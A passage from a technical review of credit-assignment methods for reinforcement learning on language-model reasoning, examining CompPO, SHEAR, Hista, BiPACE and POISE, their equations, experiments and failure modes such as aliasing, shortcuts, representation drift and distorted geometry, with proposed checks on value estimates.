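*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, August 2026) describes such a critic as part of CompPO, a variant of PPO. The critic reuses the policy's hidden states from several upper layers and adds fewer than 0.5% new parameters. One output head predicts value from the current token's vector. Another uses a weighted average of earlier tokens' vectors, with weights based on the policy's attention to each token.

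CompPO combines this critic with an idea called computation-conditioned credit transport. At each token it calculates a gate κₜ between 0 and 1, which is higher when the last layer's attention is concentrated on a few earlier tokens. The gate decides how much weight each output head gets, and it replaces the discount γ in PPO's formulas:

δₜ = rₜ + κₜV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

Âₜ = δₜ + λκₜÂₜ₊₁.

More of the later credit therefore passes back through tokens where attention is concentrated. Shi and colleagues don't claim that attention identifies the tokens that caused success. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with five seeds and varied the gate and the critic separately.

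| Gate | Critic | Final accuracy | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.61 | Standard | 52.6% | −0.15 |
| Varies by token | Standard | 55.2% | −0.08 |
| Fixed at 0.61 | CompPO | 56.4% | 0.45 |
| Varies by token | CompPO | 61.4% | 0.52 |

GRPO reached 53.8%. Randomly shuffling the gates between tokens lowered CompPO's score to 58.7%, so the match between gates and tokens seems to matter. All four versions share the policy's features in the same way, so the experiment compares two critic designs and doesn't isolate the benefit of using the policy's hidden states.

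The published formulas don't explain these gains. With κ = 0.61 and λ = 0.95, the direct weight of the final reward falls by a factor of 0.58 per token, to about 0.00002 after 20 tokens. The same discount applies to the critic's targets, so even a perfect critic would predict a value of only 0.00005 twenty tokens before a certain success. The variable gate can't exceed about 0.80, so it has the same problem over slightly longer distances. Responses could be 16,000 tokens long, and nearly all tokens would receive no usable information about the outcome. Shi and colleagues note that they still have to reconcile the gate in their code with the published equation.

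The training software adjusted its settings partly according to accuracy on the same 500 problems that supplied the scores above. The gains were smaller on seven other benchmarks, where CompPO averaged 61.7%, compared with 57.5% for GRPO and 58.2% for the untrained model. GRPO with four times as many rollouts per update reached 60.2%. Shi and colleagues didn't record running time or memory, so it isn't clear how much of either CompPO saves compared with a full critic.

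When a critic shares the policy's network, designers must choose whether training the critic should also change that network. The CompPO paper leaves this choice to the code. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for robot navigation in unlit industrial sites, blocks the critic's gradients from the shared network because they can interfere with the policy while the critic is still inaccurate. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also blocks them, in a critic that predicts one value per trajectory. A critic whose gradients are blocked can use only information already in the policy's hidden states, whereas a full critic can learn its own features.

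*TPPO* (2026) instead changes the critic's output, so that it predicts the log-odds of success at the start and then how much each token changes them. These per-token changes correspond more directly to the tokens' advantages. *VETTA* (2026) trains an agent's critic to predict values for both turns and tokens.

### How SHEAR weights tokens

SHEAR, the method in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), compares each part of a rollout with rollouts that had the opposite outcome, instead of predicting value. It is based on the idea that a failed rollout resembles successful ones until it goes wrong.

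SHEAR divides each rollout into overlapping spans of 100 tokens that start every 25 tokens, and represents each span as the set of its 100 last-layer hidden states. It compares two spans by their Wasserstein distance. For sets of equal size, this is the average distance between paired vectors, with the vectors paired one to one to make that average as small as possible. For example, if the vectors were single numbers, the distance between {1, 4} and {2, 7} would be (1 + 3)/2 = 2, because 1 is paired with 2 and 4 with 7. Hista's MinDistance instead lets several vectors share one partner. SHEAR approximates the Wasserstein distance to save time.

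For each span k, SHEAR finds the distance dₖ to the closest span in any rollout with the opposite outcome. It then rescales the rollout's GRPO advantage Â at each token t:

ωₜ = max dₖ / n̄, taken over all spans that contain token t,

Ãₜ = ωₜ Â.

Here n̄ is the average length of the group's hidden-state vectors. If every rollout in a group has the same outcome, GRPO's advantages are zero anyway.

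The following example uses invented distances for the two failed rollouts, treats each step as one span, and sets n̄ to 100. The GRPO advantage, without division by the standard deviation, is −0.5 for every step in these rollouts. The distances are based on the assumption that hidden states partly reflect wording, so C's setup, written in words, is far from A's and B's equations, while D's equation is close to them.

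| Step | Distance | Weight | SHEAR advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: sound setup | 80 | 0.8 | −0.40 | +0.17 |
| C: arithmetic slip | 90 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| D: swapped prices | 50 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| D: correct algebra | 60 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0 |

The weights are always positive, so SHEAR can reduce the penalty on C's valid setup but can't turn it into a reward. With these distances, SHEAR also penalises that setup more than it penalises D's mistake.

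### Does distance follow reasoning quality?

Chen, He and colleagues tested the idea by sampling eight rollouts of each problem in MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They kept the 83.8% of problems that had both correct and incorrect rollouts, so that they could compare the two. Every 25 tokens, they sampled 16 continuations and recorded the share that succeeded. They left out spans containing the final answer.

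Average success at each position fell along the rollout while average distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. This correlation is weak evidence about individual rollouts, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions have a strong negative correlation.

Average success should not fall as rollouts proceed, because a state's value is the average of the values that can follow it. The observed decline may mean that the sample changes, for example because successful rollouts tend to finish sooner and so contribute fewer late positions.

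When Chen, He and colleagues compared rollouts at similar positions, the correlation was only −0.055 early in the response and reached −0.225 later. SHEAR could therefore get much of its signal from position.

Local changes provide better evidence. Between neighbouring positions in the same rollout, changes in distance and changes in success had a correlation of −0.42. This figure covers only positions where measured success changed by at least 1/16, or one continuation, so it excludes those with no measured change. Many of the remaining changes are still due to chance, because if the true value is 0.5, the difference between two estimates from 16 continuations each has a standard error of about 0.18. Such noise normally weakens a correlation, so the true relationship at these positions may be stronger than −0.42.

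In another test, the researchers grouped spans by distance and calculated an AUC within each group for how well continuation success separates spans of correct rollouts from spans of incorrect ones. The AUC rose from about 0.65 for the smallest distances to more than 0.97 for the largest. This doesn't show that distance can separate correct from incorrect, because all the spans in a group have nearly the same distance.

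### Errors and unusual methods

A large distance means only that nothing similar appears in the rollouts with the opposite outcome. An error can cause this, but so can a valid method that no successful rollout used. Taking the closest span from the whole opposite group reduces the problem, since a valid method then needs to match a span in only one successful rollout. Larger groups make a match more likely, which may be why SHEAR's lead over GRPO grew when Chen, He and colleagues raised the number of rollouts from 8 to 16.

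One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to distinguish a different but valid approach from a mistake. The problem asks how many sets of four whole numbers meet certain conditions, and the correct answer is 870. Two successful rollouts factor an equation. A failed one writes a short program that would count the solutions correctly, but then invents its output, 2450. The program would look unlike the successful solutions even though it is valid, and the only mistake is the invented output.

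SHEAR can also keep penalising a failed rollout heavily after its mistake, because the rollout can stay far from the successful ones until it ends. The true advantage is most negative at the mistake and zero for D's correct algebra.

Extra weight on distant spans makes more sense in successful rollouts. Chen, He and colleagues found that larger distances went with lower continuation success in correct rollouts as well. Success from such a state was less expected, so the formula R − V(s) would also give it more credit.

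### What the separation theorem assumes

Chen, He and colleagues support SHEAR with a theorem about a correct and an incorrect rollout of the same problem. They assume that up to some point τ, the hidden states of both rollouts at each position are independent samples from the same distribution. After τ, the incorrect rollout's states come from different distributions. They also assume that no vector is longer than M, and that the expected distance between a sample of n vectors and the distribution it was drawn from is at most CMn^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions and C is a constant.

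Let η = 2CMn^(−1/d) be the allowance for sampling noise, and D the distance between the two true distributions after τ. The theorem states that

expected distance before τ ≤ η,

expected distance after τ ≥ D − η.

If D is greater than 2η, spans after τ are therefore further apart on average than spans before it.

The theorem's assumptions hold equally well when τ is a switch to another valid method rather than an error. The theorem also assumes equal distributions before τ, which excludes the difficulty in C, where a sound setup is worded differently from the successful ones. Neighbouring hidden states aren't independent samples, because they share almost all their text.

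The noise allowance is also very large. For 100 vectors with 3,000 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.998, so using 100 vectors instead of one reduces the allowance by only 0.2%. Two distributions within a radius of M can be at most 2M apart, so D can exceed 2η only if C is below about 1/2. The paper gives no value for C. Hidden states may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions, which would reduce the allowance, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

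SHEAR uses the smallest of the distances to many spans, and the proof for this case has a gap. The proof requires a bound on the largest sampling error among those spans, but it uses the bound for a single span. The expected maximum of many errors can be much larger than the expected size of each one.

### Results in mathematics and code

The table shows average percentage scores on five mathematics and five programming benchmarks. The mathematics scores are means over three seeds, with standard deviations.

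| Task | Model | GRPO | SHEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 ± 0.8 | 51.2 ± 0.8 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 ± 0.4 | 26.2 ± 0.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4 ± 0.4 | 46.9 ± 1.0 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| Code | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-14B | 67.1 | 67.7 |

SHEAR gained about 1.5 points in mathematics and 0.6 to 1.1 in code, and added 7% to 16% to training time. In mathematics it also did better than two methods that used a separately trained model to score individual reasoning steps. But each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks themselves, which were run every five training steps. This raises the scores of all methods and makes small differences between them less reliable.

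*Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) independently tests SHEAR as a comparison method on Qwen3-8B. SHEAR raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.2% to 60.9% with one variant of GRPO and from 60.2% to 61.9% with DAPO. With the first variant, weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty, a simpler signal, reached 60.8%, so using hidden states added only 0.1 percentage points.

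Two other measures that compare whole sets of vectors did nearly as well as the Wasserstein distance, but the cosine distance between the spans' average vectors scored 48.4%, slightly below GRPO's 48.8%. Cosine distance also did badly in the Hista experiments.

SHEAR still beat GRPO when Chen, He and colleagues gave every rollout the same average weight, so the gain doesn't depend on weighting some rollouts more than others. Their ablations don't include weights that rise only with token position. CompPO's experiments included a similar control, with gates that depended only on a token's position, and it recovered part of CompPO's gain. Because SHEAR's hidden-state distance also tends to rise along a rollout, a position-only control would show how much the hidden-state comparison contributes beyond position.

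## How learned representations mislead value estimates

Hista, BiPACE, POISE and SHEAR all depend on hidden states carrying usable information about future reward. This can fail in four ways. States with different values can have nearly the same vector (aliasing). A probe can learn a feature that merely accompanies success, such as length (a shortcut). Training can change both the vectors and the values they should predict (drift). Distances between vectors can depend mostly on features unrelated to value (distorted geometry). Experiments on language models demonstrate parts of each problem but rarely measure the resulting error in value, so effects that haven't been measured are inferred here from how the methods work.

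### Aliasing

One wrong digit can ruin a solution while barely changing its representation. Hista is vulnerable to this because its distance adds up differences over the whole text. In its running average, a changed token contributes at most 30% of the next vector that Hista keeps, and about a sixth as much of the one after. The digit therefore has little direct effect on a state with 200 such vectors. Attention can carry its effect to the vectors of later tokens, but Hista can separate the correct and incorrect states only if those later changes are large compared with ordinary differences in wording.

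Similar cases occur in agent prompts. BiPACE's prompt for ALFWorld includes the current turn number, and a rollout ends after 50 turns. Two prompts might differ only in whether the turn number is 5 or 45, although the second agent has few turns left. Wang and colleagues report a mean Δt of 14.7 for BiPACE's groups on ALFWorld. If Δt is the number of turns between members, the groups often mix early and late steps. Exact matching of observations does no better, at 15.4.

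In the calibration of BiPACE's smaller model, a radius of 0.10 produced a single cluster, which contained states from all six task families. Averaging the vectors over the whole prompt gave at most two clusters in most tests, probably because much of each prompt is a fixed template. These results demonstrate aliasing, in which different situations are grouped as if they were the same. BiPACE's training clusters may also mix states with different values, but this is only an inference.

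Closeness isn't always misleading. Chen, He and colleagues compared 23,704 spans from correct rollouts with 21,352 from incorrect ones. Among spans that were close to the opposite group, those from correct and incorrect rollouts had almost the same distribution of continuation success, as one would expect if nearby states usually had similar values. But many of these spans may come from early in the response, where most attempts still have similar chances of success.

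The information may also be present even when the distance is small. Two vectors of length 1 that differ by 0.1 have a cosine distance of 0.005, far inside BiPACE's radius. If that difference lies in a direction that separates correct from swapped prices, a probe trained on values could learn to detect it, even though it barely affects a distance that treats all directions alike.

In the four rollouts, giving the sound setup m and the faulty setup n the same vector has the same effect as the wrong merger described earlier. Both setups get an estimated value of 1/2. The table shows the resulting credit for every step.

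| Rollout | Step | True advantage | Reward minus merged average | Change in merged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | sound setup | +1/6 | +1/2 | 0 |
| A and B | correct algebra | +1/3 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| C | sound setup | +1/6 | −1/2 | 0 |
| C | arithmetic slip | −2/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| D | faulty setup | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| D | correct algebra | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Using reward minus average as the credit gives the same credits as GRPO. Using the change in value instead moves the blame in D from the faulty setup to the correct algebra. Penalizing the algebra has no effect on average, because every continuation from n fails and gets the same penalty.

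Training on the change in value could therefore teach the model to avoid C's slip but not D's swapped prices. Even with perfect algebra, the model would choose the faulty setup a quarter of the time, so its success rate would stop at 75% unless it learned to notice the error and start again.

GiGPO and BiPACE limit this damage by adding GRPO's whole-rollout advantage, which still assigns −1/2 to D's setup. A method that relies only on changes in estimated value lacks this protection. Another remedy is to use Monte Carlo values to learn which directions in the hidden states matter, instead of weighting them all equally.

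### Shortcuts

A probe can use anything that predicts its target in the training data, including difficulty, length, writing style and confidence. Whether this is a problem depends on the target. POISE predicts how often the model solves a prompt, so its probe should measure difficulty. But difficulty doesn't help divide credit within a rollout, because the prompt is the same at every step.

Choi and colleagues tested how well POISE's inputs predict the value of unseen mathematics prompts. They then trained Qwen3-4B using baselines predicted from most of these inputs. Before this training, the model scored 25.8%.

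| Probe input | Correlation with measured value | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.49 | not tested |
| Prompt hidden states | 0.57 | 47.5% |
| Average next-token uncertainty | 0.78 | 46.3% |
| Reasoning hidden states | 0.82 | 48.7% |
| All inputs except length | 0.83 | 50.1% |

The uncertainty input has only three numbers, yet it predicts value almost as well as thousands of hidden-state coordinates. Much of what the full probe predicts may therefore be predictable from the model's confidence alone. The hidden states still seem to add something useful in training, although Choi and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between runs.

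Estimates that correlated better with value didn't always lead to better training results. The prompt-only probe predicted value much less well than uncertainty did, but training with the probe gave a score 1.2 points higher. The probe needs only one rollout per prompt, so its training batches covered twice as many prompts.

Choi and colleagues conclude from the weaker length result that the probe doesn't simply rely on length. This is reasonable, but a correlation of 0.49 is large enough that length could still contribute. Comparing only responses of similar length would show how much the hidden states add beyond length.

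The choice of layer made little difference. Across 18 layers of Qwen3-4B, the full probe's correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.83. Even the first layer gave 0.81, although the network has barely begun to process the text there. The probe also received the three uncertainty figures at every layer, and those figures alone reach 0.78, so this test can't show which layers contain information about value, but repeating it without the figures would.

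Shortcuts become harmful when their relation to the target changes. During POISE's main run on Qwen3-4B, average response length fell from about 6,500 to 4,500 tokens. A 5,000-token response was shorter than average at the start and might have indicated an easy problem, but later it was longer than average and might have indicated a hard one. A fixed probe that had learned to rely on length at the start would misjudge such responses later.

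A probe can also fail on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Choi and colleagues avoid this in their main runs by training separate probes for mathematics, code and all other subjects. In their prediction tests, they trained a probe for each dataset, and accuracy still varied. With Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.87 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.61 on another. They didn't test any probe on a dataset other than its own, so it is an inference that a POISE probe would lose accuracy on a new subject.

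The best way to guard against suspected shortcuts is to train a second probe on them alone and measure how much the hidden states improve on its predictions. For credit within a rollout, the comparison should use states from the same problem and at similar positions, so that difficulty and position can't explain the result.

### Drift

Training changes both the hidden state a text produces and the text's value. If the model stops making arithmetic slips, the value of m rises from 2/3 towards 1. A probe fitted before that training might keep predicting 2/3, even if the hidden state at m had not changed.

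POISE deals with this by refitting its probe at every training step on recent rollouts. Each step produces 512 rollouts, so its store of 4,096 examples covers at least the last eight steps. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with the average reward of eight fresh rollouts per validation prompt. The error and correlation stayed stable, although the average training reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps.

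This shows that a refitted probe can keep up with a changing language model. Choi and colleagues didn't keep a frozen copy of the probe for comparison, so their result doesn't show how quickly an old probe would have failed.

Their training log is a less sensitive test. It shows an average error between 0.28 and 0.33 for Qwen3-4B, with a slight upward trend. If the error is measured against the other rollout's reward, as in the probe's training, even a correct prediction of 0.5 is always off by 0.5, because the reward is either 0 or 1. Most of the logged error could then be chance, which would hide a moderate decline in the probe's accuracy.

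In the SHEAR experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods that used a separate, fixed model to score reasoning steps reached 41.2% and 37.4%, well below GRPO's 45.4%. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that the fixed model's scores became less accurate as the policy changed, though the evidence for this is indirect.

This decline was not measured, and the step scores may have been a poor fit for the 14-billion-parameter model from the start. On the two smaller models, one of the methods did about as well as GRPO. Measuring the accuracy of the step scores at several points in training would distinguish a decline from a poor initial fit.

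A fixed cluster radius can also become unsuitable as representations drift. In deep reinforcement learning, an extreme form of drift is representation collapse, in which a network's vectors come to vary along only a few directions. If this happened in a language model, states that the radius once separated could all fall into one cluster.

BiPACE's published figures show no sign of such a collapse. Between steps 10 and 140, its share of singleton groups fell by about a fifth, while the share under exact observation matching fell by about two fifths. If the vectors had contracted sharply, BiPACE's share should have fallen faster. This is weak evidence, because the two figures come from different training runs and neither measures distance between vectors. Collapse in BiPACE therefore remains a possibility inferred from other networks and has not been demonstrated.

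Wang and colleagues list the fixed radius as a limitation. They adjust the radius until the median cluster contains four to eight steps, but only at the first training step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this gave radii between 0.07 and 0.13. Repeating the adjustment during training would keep cluster sizes steady as the vectors change. But it would produce those sizes even if no two states had similar values, so a separate check is needed to see whether states in the same cluster have similar values.

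### Distorted geometry

Coordinates that vary most have the most influence on the distance between vectors. If one coordinate has 100 times the standard deviation of each of 1,000 others, it accounts for about 91% of the average squared distance. If that coordinate mainly reflects punctuation or position, the nearest neighbours will be states with similar punctuation or position.

A large component shared by all vectors causes a different problem. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length c and an individual part of length u, all at right angles to each other. The cosine distance between any two vectors is then

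d = u² / (c² + u²).

If the shared part is twice as long as the individual part, the distance is 0.20. If it is three times as long, the distance falls to 0.10, and a step that BiPACE would have kept separate can join the cluster even though the differences between the states haven't changed. A large shared part could explain the single cluster in the smaller model's calibration, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

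The next table shows how three changes to the vectors would affect each method, according to its formula.

| Change | BiPACE | Hista | SHEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors double in length | none | none | none |
| The shared part grows | more states share a cluster | none | smaller weights for all tokens |
| An irrelevant coordinate varies more | clusters follow that coordinate | neighbours follow that coordinate | weights follow that coordinate |

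Before each attention or feed-forward block, the transformer described in Chen and colleagues' proof divides the raw vector by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A coordinate that is large in the raw vector can therefore have little influence on the next calculation, but Hista's distances still count it in full.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that hidden states have an unusual shape, which could make them poor representations. They respond that Hista improved on the group average for every model they tested. This result supports Hista's distance as a whole but doesn't show which coordinates help and which hurt.

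Cosine distance performed poorly in Hista and SHEAR, which shows that the choice of distance matters. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that the direction of a span's average vector partly reflects wording. A radius also isn't comparable across layers. In BiPACE's calibration, a radius of 0.05 produced 2, 4, 3, 12, 9, 4 and 4 clusters at seven layers, ordered from early to late. A few large coordinates may cause these effects, but this is an inference, because none of the experiments removed or rescaled those coordinates.

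SHEAR's distances also have a large constant part. On MATH500, the average distance to the opposite group was about 0.67 in the first quarter of the positions and 0.75 in the last, so nearly 90% of the later distance was present before most rollouts had much chance to go wrong. The weights depend mainly on this constant part and only slightly on the increase.

Subtracting the average vector from hidden states removes the component they share, and scaling every coordinate to the same variance keeps a few high-variance coordinates from dominating. POISE does both before fitting its probe. However, scaling can also magnify coordinates that contain only noise. A probe can learn to give these coordinates little weight, but distances between the scaled vectors have no learned weights to reduce the noise, so each correction needs testing against measured values.

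### How the use of an estimate changes the harm

The harm from an error depends on where it enters the training formula. Errors in a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response only add noise. Too much noise can slow training or make it unstable, but it doesn't push the model towards a different goal.

If the baseline b(y) depends on the response, training maximises R − b(y) on average. If a probe used as the baseline predicts high rewards for short, confident answers, training would discourage those answers because they increase the amount subtracted. POISE's score fell by more than nine points when each rollout supplied its own baseline.

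Adding the same estimate to the reward would have the opposite effect. Training would maximise R + b(y) and so encourage short, confident answers, whether or not they were correct. When Li and colleagues used the raw score of their length-biased critic as the reward, responses became much shorter. Training against an internal signal can also change the signal without changing the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

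Using an estimate as a weight changes what the model learns in a less obvious way. Suppose a sound setup is equally likely to succeed in equations or in words, with a success rate of 2/3. SHEAR might give both versions a weight of 0.6 in successful rollouts. In failed ones, it might give equations 0.5 and words 0.8, because wording is further from that of the successful rollouts. With GRPO advantages of +1/2 and −1/2, the average credits are

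equations: 2/3 × 0.30 − 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.12,

words: 2/3 × 0.30 − 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.07.

The two setups are equally good, but training favours equations. More rollouts wouldn't correct this, because the difference is in the average. These weights are invented, and Chen, He and colleagues didn't test whether SHEAR makes solutions more uniform. Counting the different solution methods before and after training would show whether it does.

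### Checking an estimate

The most direct test is to compare the estimate with the outcomes of fresh continuations from held-out states. These states should come from problems that were not used to fit the probe or choose the radius. For methods like Hista, the estimate must also exclude the outcomes of the rollouts that supplied the test states, since it could otherwise include them through neighbouring states.

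With K continuations per state, let p̂ be their average reward and f the estimate. The average of

(f − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1)

gives the estimate's mean squared error without the noise from sampling continuations. This works with as few as two continuations per state, so a limited budget can cover many states instead of measuring a few very precisely.

Researchers can test for aliasing directly by writing two edited versions of each correct intermediate solution, one with different wording and one with a wrong digit. They can then sample fresh continuations to confirm which edit lowered the success rate. A useful representation should usually place the original closer to the reworded version than to the one with the wrong digit. In the example, A's setup should be closer to C's than to D's.

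Researchers should also calculate explained variance, EVPO's criterion, separately within each problem. Adding 0.2 to every prediction leaves explained variance unchanged, so the average error needs a separate check. In POISE's runs, the average advantage stayed slightly negative. The probe's predictions may have been slightly too high, or the logged average may have been weighted toward longer rollouts.

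An estimate can pass this test and still be too inaccurate for dividing credit between steps. If two successive estimates have independent errors of about 0.1, the change between them has an error of about 0.14, nearly as large as the true credit of 0.17 for a sound setup in the example. Researchers who use changes in value to assign credit should therefore compare the estimated changes with changes in Monte Carlo value.

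The important quantity for a cluster is how much its members' values differ. The rewards in a training log can't show this if each state has only one outcome. If half the rollouts in a cluster succeed, its states might all have a value of 1/2, or some might always lead to success and the rest always to failure.

One fresh continuation per state is enough to detect a mixture over many states. It provides a second outcome alongside that of the original rollout, as long as the policy hasn't changed and the researcher chose the states without looking at their outcomes. If all members of a cluster have the same value, two outcomes from one state should agree no more often than outcomes from different members in different rollouts. In general,

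agreement within a state − agreement between states = 2 × variance of the values.

If states m and n share a cluster, two outcomes from the same state agree 2/3 of the time, while outcomes from states drawn at random from the cluster agree half the time. The difference of 1/6 shows that m and n should not have been merged.

A text-only control tests whether the hidden states add anything. BiPACE's character hash is one example, and Wang and colleagues used a different radius for it, 0.25, to get clusters of similar size. Larger groups give less noisy averages, so an unmatched comparison could favour whichever method merges more states. Random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone. Length, position and next-token uncertainty are also worth testing because they take almost no extra computation.

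Researchers should repeat these tests during training, as Choi and colleagues did every 40 steps. Comparing each refitted probe with a frozen copy of the first would show how much refitting helps. For clusters, researchers can run the same saved texts through each new checkpoint and count the pairs that fall within the radius. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the count must come from the representation. Sampling new continuations from those texts shows whether the values have changed too. If the estimate no longer beats the group average on held-out states, training can use that average until a refitted probe or a new radius passes the test.
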